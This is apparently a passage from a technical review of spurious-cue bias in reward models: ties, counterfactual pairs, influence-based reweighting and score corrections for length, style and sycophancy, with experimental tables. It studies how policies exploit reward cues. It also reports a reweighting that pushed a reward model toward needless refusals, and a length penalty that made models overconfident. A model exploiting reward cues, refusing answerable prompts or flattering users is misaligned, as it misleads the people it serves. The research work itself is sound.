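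| Accuracy with the cue reversed | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random ties | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 75.5% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Without any ties the model scored 30.5%, compared with 64.2% in the first hotel experiment, so the two versions of the task are not comparable. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 98% on the hotel task, but on the emoji task it fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with the full pool. Some loss is expected when a model stops using a cue that predicts the label.

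A single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another family, gave a similar result. With 500 ties on hotels, selection by score gap reached 62.6%, compared with 27.2% for random selection. The selection rule that takes more compute reached 66.2% there but did slightly worse than score gap on emojis, so there is little reason to use it.

### Ties and the maximum-margin solution

Neither paper discusses how ties affect the maximum-margin solution, but the earlier worked example can be extended to include them. If a developer adds each tie in both orders, the two copies have contradictory labels, so no reward model can separate them. In Ji and Telgarsky's analysis, the weights grow only in directions that keep the margin on the tie at zero. For an output layer on shared features with no capacity to memorize, a single such tie removes length from the limiting direction.

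If a tied pair appears only once, with a random label, a flexible model can memorize that label using a feature unique to the pair. If the pair appears in both orders, the model can still keep its weight on length and use such a feature to cancel the effect of length on that pair.

Both routes have a cost in weight norm. Let s be length's share of an aligned margin and m the size of a private feature. Cancelling length on a tie in both orders adds s²/m² to the squared norm. Memorizing a tie that appears once takes a private weight of (1 − s)/m if the coin favoured the longer answer and (1 + s)/m if it favoured the shorter one, which adds (1 + s²)/m² on average. The extra 1 doesn't depend on s, so both kinds of tie discourage length equally. With k opposing pairs and T ties, length's share becomes

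s = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + (4k + T)/m²).

With B = 3, m = 6 and one opposing pair, length's share falls from 82% to 69% with eight ties and to 47% with 32. If the private features are ten times as large, length's share is still 89% with 32 ties. Ties therefore have little effect on the limit when the model can memorize pairs with small weights.

Over many passes, it still makes a practical difference whether a tie appears in both orders or only one. With both orders, the average loss per copy can't fall below 0.69, which keeps the score gap small. A tie that appears only once can end up with one answer scoring much higher than the other, even though it is no better.

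The published experiments don't test any of this. The language models were trained for one pass, with one random label per tie, and the linear models had far too few weights to separate thousands of noisy pairs. The gains must have come from weakening a cue that was predictive or easy to learn. The experiments are good evidence that training on ties reduces reliance on the shortcut, but they don't support the maximum-margin explanation of it.

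### Neutral and counterfactual pairs

To create ties of this kind, the developer must know the cue. Tianqi Liu and colleagues' 2025 method, RRM, avoids this requirement by labelling two answers written for other prompts as a tie for the current one. Neither addresses that prompt, so the reward model should have no reason to prefer either. The two answers can differ in length, formatting and many other ways that the developer hasn't identified.

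RRM gives these neutral pairs soft labels instead of random ones. With a soft label of one half, the loss is the average of the losses for the two orders, so the pair has the same effect as a tie included in both orders, and training can't separate it.

Moya and colleagues point out that two answers to different prompts generally differ in more than cues. If one is accurate and well organized and the other is careless, calling them equal also reduces the weight on accuracy and organization. Their theory doesn't cover such pairs, and they did not test them.

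Counterfactual pairs are made by editing an answer. An edit can change the style without affecting the quality, which produces a tie, or it can lower the quality and keep the style. Crome (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate such pairs and, according to Wang and colleagues, also tries to avoid specifying the cue in advance.

Unlike a tie, the second kind of edit gives the model evidence about quality that doesn't involve the cue. In the worked example with a predictive cue, suppose 30% of the training pairs differ by one unit of quality and have equal cues. The cue's share falls from 36% to 20%, as it did with 30% ties, but the weight on quality rises to 1.52 instead of 1.38. On these figures, quality-only edits are the better choice if a developer can make them cleanly. Their labels also reflect a real difference in quality, so memorizing them does less harm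 than memorizing the labels on ties.

### Can a developer build reliable ties?

In the hotel task, each hotel's exact quality is known, and a program can change the lobby size without changing anything else. Nobody knows the exact quality of a chatbot's answer, and lengthening it usually adds new content. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* acknowledges that its theory doesn't provide a way to construct ties and that finding them automatically remains an open problem.

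Its main reply is that ties don't have to be exact, as long as the two answers differ much more in the cue than in quality. The hotel ties were already approximate. In a linear simulation, the variance of the quality differences within ties was 2% of the variance of the cue differences, and the ties still reduced reliance on the cue about as much as the theory predicted.

But that simulation drew quality and cue differences independently, so the longer answer was as likely to be worse as better. With real answers, the errors may all favor the same side. Suppose the longer answer in every supposed tie is better by half the average quality gap. In the worked example, with 30% ties, length's share drops to 10% instead of 20%. With 50% ties, its weight turns negative and the model penalizes length. Human judges could detect this by comparing the answers in the supposed ties before training. If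 they prefer the longer answer clearly more than half the time, the pairs are not ties.

For known or suspected cues, *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* recommends edits that preserve the content. Moya and colleagues add that selection fits the common case where a developer trains a model, notices that it favours long answers and wants to retrain it. The developer then knows the cue and can use the biased model to score candidate ties. They say that building a useful pool for unknown cues is still an open question.

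Ties are harder to build for agreement with the user. A developer could write equally good answers that agree and disagree with the user on a matter of taste, but on a factual question at most one of them is right, so the pair is not a tie. Ties also add resistance only along the directions in which their answers differ. If the reward model represents agreement about art and agreement about politics separately, ties about art won't affect how it scores agreement about politics.

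Another objection is that all the tie results come from controlled tasks with planted cues. Both papers argue that a test needs this control because nobody can reverse a cue in natural data while holding quality fixed. That justifies the design, but both papers leave it to future work to test whether ties would help a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences.

### Reweighting the pairs already collected

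In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed how to reduce a style bias without writing any new training pairs. Their method estimates each pair's susceptibility, which is the change in the model's loss on a benchmark when that pair gets slightly more weight.

The method starts from a trained reward model and uses noisy training steps to sample many slightly different models near it. It then measures how the loss on each training pair varies across these models with the loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If the models that fit a training pair well also do well on the Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The method makes the smallest changes to the weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, then trains a new reward model on the reweighted data.

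The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 Skywork pairs, with results averaged over five runs. One version set a target for each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels. The other also divided the benchmark into five domains, for 15 targets in total.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
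| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

When style is separated from correctness as before, the three-target version reduces the effect of style from 0.67 to 0.23 standard deviations and the effect of correctness from 0.48 to 0.40. The 15-target version reduces the effect of style to 0.43 and leaves the effect of correctness almost unchanged. Most of the gain on Hard pairs therefore comes from weaker reliance on style.

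On chat questions, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, almost equal to Easy accuracy, so the average preference for elaborate style had disappeared. But on code questions, it only rose from 29.1% to 29.4%.

The three-target version also lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on RM-Bench's sensitive-sounding prompts that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. The method had treated these pairs as a source of length bias and cut their average weight to 0.27, although the model also learns from them not to refuse needlessly. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and left the gain on Hard pairs intact.

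Fixed positive weights can't change the maximum-margin limit on separable pairs, but some of these weights are negative. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 5.3% of the pairs in the three-target version and 18.1% in the 15-target version. Swapping turns aligned pairs into opposing pairs, which changes the limit. It also introduces labels that nobody gave, which might contribute to the lower scores on RewardBench 2.

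Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips. The three-target weights carried over well to other sizes of Gemma 2, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains come partly from training for the test, because RM-Bench was used both to set the targets and to measure the result. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

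### Removing a named cue from the score

Other methods don't change the training pairs. ODIN, from Lichang Chen and colleagues (2024), puts two output heads on the same hidden state. One head captures the part of the reward that correlates with length, and the developer scores answers with only the other head. SteerRM, from Sun and colleagues (2026), needs no new training. It finds internal features that respond to Markdown formatting and suppresses them when the reward model processes an answer. Wang and colleagues report that it raised one reward model's Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by 10.3 points and lowered its Easy accuracy by 5.5. The probe correction of Fein and colleagues also works on a trained model.

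Some corrections come with an exact guarantee. Suppose a developer measures several cues on a fixed set of answers and finds the linear combination that best predicts the score. Subtracting the estimated length term gives

corrected score = score − g × length,

where g is the coefficient on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that on the same set of answers the new coefficient on length is exactly zero and the coefficients on the other cues don't change. This holds whether the bias came from a margin effect, a predictive cue or early stopping.

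The guarantee can fail on answers outside the test set. Suppose a reward model's score rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and then stays flat. If the test answers all have fewer than 300 words, g is 1 point per 100 words and the correction removes the effect of length on their scores. Above 300 words, however, the corrected score falls by 1 point per 100 words, so a 600-word answer gains 3 points for length and loses 6 to the correction.

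No correction of this kind can add information about quality that the reward model lacks. The Gemma 2 reward model barely distinguished working code from broken code, so removing its style preference completely would raise its accuracy on Hard code pairs only to about 50%.

### Testing cues that were not the target

Training a language model against a corrected reward still reinforces other ways of raising the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one cue can therefore shift the optimization pressure to other cues. Under its taxonomy, a correction fully succeeds only if the true quality of the model's answers improves and no other worthless cue changes. If another cue changes and quality doesn't improve, the correction has replaced one bias with another. If quality falls and no other cue changes, the correction went too far.

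In the main experiment, the researchers used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and a strong Skywork reward model to train Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback prompts. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the language model express more confidence and get fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

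The experiment shows that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but it is weaker evidence about corrections that only cancel an existing length bias. Fein and colleagues had found that the same Skywork model already scored padded mathematics solutions too low, so a further penalty may have pushed it well into a bias against long answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also measured how length and sycophancy are coupled in the answers of eight language models, and treats such an overlap as a precondition for one bias to replace another. The direction of the overlap matters. Suppose the score is linear in both cues, the cues are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, and their covariance is K. Lowering the weight on length by g then changes the average level of sycophancy by

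−gK/β,

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If longer answers tend to be more sycophantic, K is positive and a correction for length also reduces sycophancy. If shorter answers are more sycophantic, the same correction increases it. The confidence result might have a similar cause, since hedges take up words and a model under pressure to be brief may drop them. The taxonomy counts a change in either direction, so a correction that happened to reduce sycophancy as well would still not count as a clean success.

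A fixed benchmark can't reveal these effects, because it doesn't contain the answers that the language model will write after training on the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a successful correction, a substituted bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the evaluator knows each answer's true quality. None of the 30 published methods the paper surveys has enough published evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of replacing it with another.

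The recommended test uses the corrected reward to train at least two language models or to pick the best of many answers from each. The developer then reports changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Repeating the test with the uncorrected reward would separate the effects of the correction from those of optimization in general.

Accuracy and score gaps can also give conflicting results for the targeted cue. Moya and colleagues added ties while continuing to train the biased hotel model. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy under reversed cues rose from 30.5% to 80.2%, but the average squared score gap between equally good hotels grew from 27.4 to 32.8. When they instead trained from the original starting point, that gap fell to 0.48. The continued model had seen the ordinary pairs twice, so its score gaps for real differences in quality may have grown even more, which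 would explain the better accuracy. A developer should therefore compare score gaps with the gap for a known difference in quality and also test pairs in which the cue is unrelated to quality. A model that has learned to penalize the cue can do well when the cue is reversed, but a bias in either direction lowers accuracy on these unrelated-cue pairs.
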